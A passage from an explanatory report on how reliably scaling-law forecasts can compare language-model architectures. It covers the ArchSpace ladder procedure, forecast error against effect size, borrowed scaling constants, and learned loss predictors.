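Unequal tuning may have exaggerated pre-norm's advantage in scaling. At 134 million parameters, post-norm got no more runs than pre-norm, although it was almost as hard to tune as at the smaller sizes. Its measured loss may therefore be further above its true best than it was at those sizes. Still, being hard to tune is a real drawback for a developer with a limited tuning budget. The test would also be more convincing on an open question, because the researchers knew the accepted answer to this one beforehand.

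### ArchSpace as a procedure

ArchSpace standardizes this kind of comparison. A contributor first publishes the proposed change, the reasons for it and a plan for testing it. After the experiments, the contributor submits the code, logs, checkpoints and failed trials for public review. The failed trials matter because someone who tries twenty variants and reports only the best may be reporting a lucky run.

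The new design and its baseline must use the same training data, tokenizer and validation text. The contributor trains models at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 times 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and chooses how much to retune:

| What the contributor tunes | Number of runs | Total compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with the baseline's sizes and settings reused | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Model size | 20 to 30 | 6 to 9 × 10²⁰ |
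| Model size, learning rate and batch size | 320 to 480 | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10²² |

The last row assumes four learning rates and four batch sizes for every model, an example from Wang and colleagues. The actual compute can be lower because runs that differ only in length can share the training done before the learning rate starts to fall.

In the option that uses the least compute, the contributor fits three constants to only five losses, so an unusual result at one budget can distort the whole fitted curve. Reused settings usually favour the baseline, because Wang and colleagues tuned them for it. A win for the new design is therefore fairly convincing, but if it loses, the contributor can't tell whether the design or the settings were at fault. For example, Chen and colleagues' modified transformer lost its better exponent when they trained it with the standard transformer's settings.

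Wang and colleagues built full ladders for two baselines. Their Qwen3.5 models have three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer, and their OLMo 3 models have three sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer. With their constants frozen, the fitted laws predicted the loss of four larger-budget runs to within 0.5%. These runs used up to ten times the ladders' largest budget; two used the ladders' largest models, and two used larger ones. The laws predicted settings less accurately. Within the ladders, the predicted best learning rate differed from the best measured one by 35% on average for Qwen3.5 and 23% for OLMo 3. Wang and colleagues therefore use the predicted settings only as starting points for a search.

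The next stage is a longer test in which models of about a billion parameters train on about 150 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion tokens of long documents with a context of up to 64,000 tokens. The Qwen3.5 model trained on about 130 tokens per parameter in the first part, compared with about 10 in the longest ladder run at that size. Its best learning rate was 3.6 times the prediction for the same batch size, and the frozen law overestimated its loss by 1.5%. So a law that extrapolates well to larger budgets can be noticeably less accurate for models that train on far more tokens per parameter.

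The long-document training was also necessary for a useful benchmark comparison. Before it, the Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 models averaged 27.0% and 25.2% on multiple-choice science questions, close to guessing. Afterwards they scored 51.3% and 43.8%. On RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that includes finding facts in long texts, they scored 57.0 and 36.1 with 64,000 tokens. But OLMo 3 used the settings chosen for Qwen3.5, so these scores don't fairly measure the difference between the designs. The search for those settings took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, more than ten times the compute of one run of the complete test.

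Wang and colleagues have so far applied the procedure only to the two baselines. Their results show that the ladders can produce accurate forecasts, but not that the procedure identifies new designs that will succeed in large models.

### Is the forecast error smaller than the effect?

A forecast error of 0.5% sounds small, but so are the effects that developers want to detect. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, these are the reductions in loss that correspond to different compute-equivalent gains:

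| Compute-equivalent gain | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 1.2 | 0.9% |
| 1.4 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 3.4% |

An error of 0.5% in one forecast can hide a 1.1x gain. If the forecasts for two designs are wrong by 0.5% in opposite directions, the comparison is wrong by about 1%, which is enough to hide a 1.2x gain but not a 1.4x gain.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) gives a much more pessimistic figure, an error of about 4% at best. One reason is that published results for the same architecture vary by up to 3.5% between random starting points. The paper also found no widely adopted change to model design or training that was supported by a difference of less than 4%. By that standard, even a gain of 1.4 would be too small to measure. But the paper used models from many projects, whereas Qiu and colleagues saw a variation of only about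 0.1% between identical runs in their own experiments, so a developer who controls the whole ladder of runs can detect much smaller effects.

Choshen and colleagues add that their error figures may overstate the error in comparing two designs, because the errors of the two forecasts can partly cancel. Suppose the true losses are 2.50 and 2.54, and both forecasts are 4% too high. The predictions are then about 2.60 and 2.64, which rank the designs correctly and give almost exactly the right difference.

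How much cancels depends on how closely the errors are related. If each forecast has a typical error of σ and the correlation between the errors is r, the typical error in the difference is

σ√(2(1 − r)).

With σ = 0.5% and unrelated errors, the difference between the designs has a typical error of 0.7%, which is larger than the effect of a 1.1-fold gain. If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.9, the typical error falls to 0.2%. Designs tend to share errors that come from an unsuitable formula or from something unusual in the training or validation text. Errors from tuning or random starting points usually differ between designs.

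The ArchSpace results show what can happen when the errors aren't shared. The table shows how much OLMo 3's loss exceeded Qwen3.5's for the best measured runs and for the separately fitted curves.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Measured gap | Gap between fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 10²¹ | no runs | 0.1% |

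The fitted curves may understate Qwen3.5's advantage over OLMo 3 at 10²¹ FLOPs, where they show OLMo 3 about to catch up. The frozen law for Qwen3.5 overestimated the loss of its largest test run by 0.3%, and the law for OLMo 3 underestimated its loss by 0.5%. If the same errors apply at 10²¹ FLOPs, the real gap there is about 0.9%, which corresponds to a gain of 1.2 instead of almost none.

A forecast based on the measured gap would have done better. The gap averages 0.040 in loss across the five budgets. It would narrow to about 0.017, or 0.7%, at 10²¹ FLOPs if the gain is constant and both designs share an irreducible loss and a scaling exponent of 0.18, the value implied by Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. This is one example, and the forecast would have failed if the exponents had differed. Choshen and colleagues suggest fitting scaling laws directly to the differences between designs,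 but leave this to future work.

In the longer test, the frozen laws overestimated both final losses, by 1.5% for Qwen3.5 and 0.6% for OLMo 3. These errors partly cancelled in the comparison between the designs. The laws ranked the two correctly but predicted a gap of 1.0%, compared with an actual gap of 2.0%.

The fitting procedure can matter as much as the designs. In one version of their law, Wang and colleagues fitted the effects of size and data first, then the effects of learning rate and batch size. The average error on the larger OLMo 3 runs was 0.39%. Fitting everything together reduced that error to 0.07% but was slightly less accurate for the much longer Qwen3.5 runs. A developer who chooses the procedure after seeing the larger runs could therefore change which of two similar designs appears better.

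The developer should train both designs at the same budgets on the same data, finish every learning-rate schedule, and use the same formula and fitting procedure, so that the two sets of results share as many errors as possible. Each design still needs its own tuning, because giving both the same settings adds an error that affects them differently, as it did in the comparisons of AdamW with newer optimizers.

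### Borrowing constants from other model families

Training a full ladder of models for every new design takes a lot of compute, so Choshen and colleagues tested whether a developer could reuse part of an existing scaling law. They took the two constants that describe the effect of model size, A and α, from earlier work on other transformers and fitted the remaining three to each new family of models. In principle, this requires training only one model of the new design, because its checkpoints show how loss falls as it trains on more tokens.

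In the OLMo family, checkpoints with 1 billion parameters predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. In Meta's OPT family, forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 15% to 37%, depending on the size of the smaller model. The borrowed constants worked reasonably well for most other families but failed for T5-Pile, which has a clearly different architecture. It is an *encoder-decoder* model, which reads the input and writes the output with separate parts of the network.

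Borrowing can work even though the fitted constants differ widely between families. A and α tend to rise together, so different pairs of values can produce similar curves. Across all the families, three combinations of the five constants explained 99.5% of their variation.

When used to judge a new architecture, however, this method assumes part of what the developer wants to test, which is how loss changes with model size. If the developer trains only one size, A/N^α is the same in every checkpoint, so the data can't show whether the new design benefits more or less from extra parameters. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, going from 1 to 7 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.175. If the new design gained 10% more than that, the borrowed law would overestimate the larger model's loss by about 0.017. At a loss of 2.5, this error is only 0.7%, but it is equivalent to a difference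 of about 15% in compute if loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). A forecast can therefore be within 1%, as it was for OLMo, and still miss a difference in scaling that would matter to the developer.

### Predictors trained on thousands of runs

A developer can train a model to predict loss from a run's full configuration instead of borrowing constants. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to do this in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*. Its input lists the optimizer, model size, number of layers, training tokens, learning rate, weight decay and other settings. They first fitted the two-variable law to the best runs, then trained the language model to predict how far each run's loss would deviate from the law's prediction.

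The training set contained 3,225 runs from two public collections. One came from Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers, and the other from StepLaw, which varied the learning rate and batch size of models trained with AdamW. All the runs used models with fewer than 430 million parameters. The table shows the average error in loss on larger models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters and up to ten times the compute of any run in the training set.

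| Method | Optimizer comparison | StepLaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Smaller model trained from scratch | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| XGBoost | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| Two-variable law | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Two-variable law for each optimizer | 0.021 | not tested |

The two-variable law was at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted it to well-tuned runs but tested it on poorly tuned ones too. It predicts the same result for every run with the same model size and number of tokens, whatever the other settings. The fine-tuned model could predict different results for such runs. For instance, it correctly predicted that the optimizer Lion would benefit from stronger weight decay than AdamW in a larger model.

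At a loss of 3, an average error of 0.017 is about 0.6%, slightly more than the effect of a 1.1-fold gain. The predictor could therefore help choose settings or reject a poor recipe, but it would not reliably distinguish two good designs. It also tended to recommend learning rates that were too high for models far larger than those in its training data, perhaps because small models usually need higher rates. In Li and Liu's comparison on the Delphi runs, a fine-tuned language model was the least accurate method.

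The tests don't show how well the predictor would work on a new optimizer or architecture. Zhang and colleagues held out the larger models for testing, but they didn't hold out all the runs of any one optimizer. The Lion result, for example, depended on smaller Lion runs in the training data. The data also contained no mixture-of-experts or linear-attention models, two of the architectures that developers most want to evaluate.

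Zhang and colleagues expect that the predictor can't extrapolate to a completely new architecture. They suggest training it further on some runs of the new design, which might take fewer runs than fitting a scaling law from scratch. They did not test how many runs this would take. A developer would still need to tune those runs well enough to know what the new design can do.
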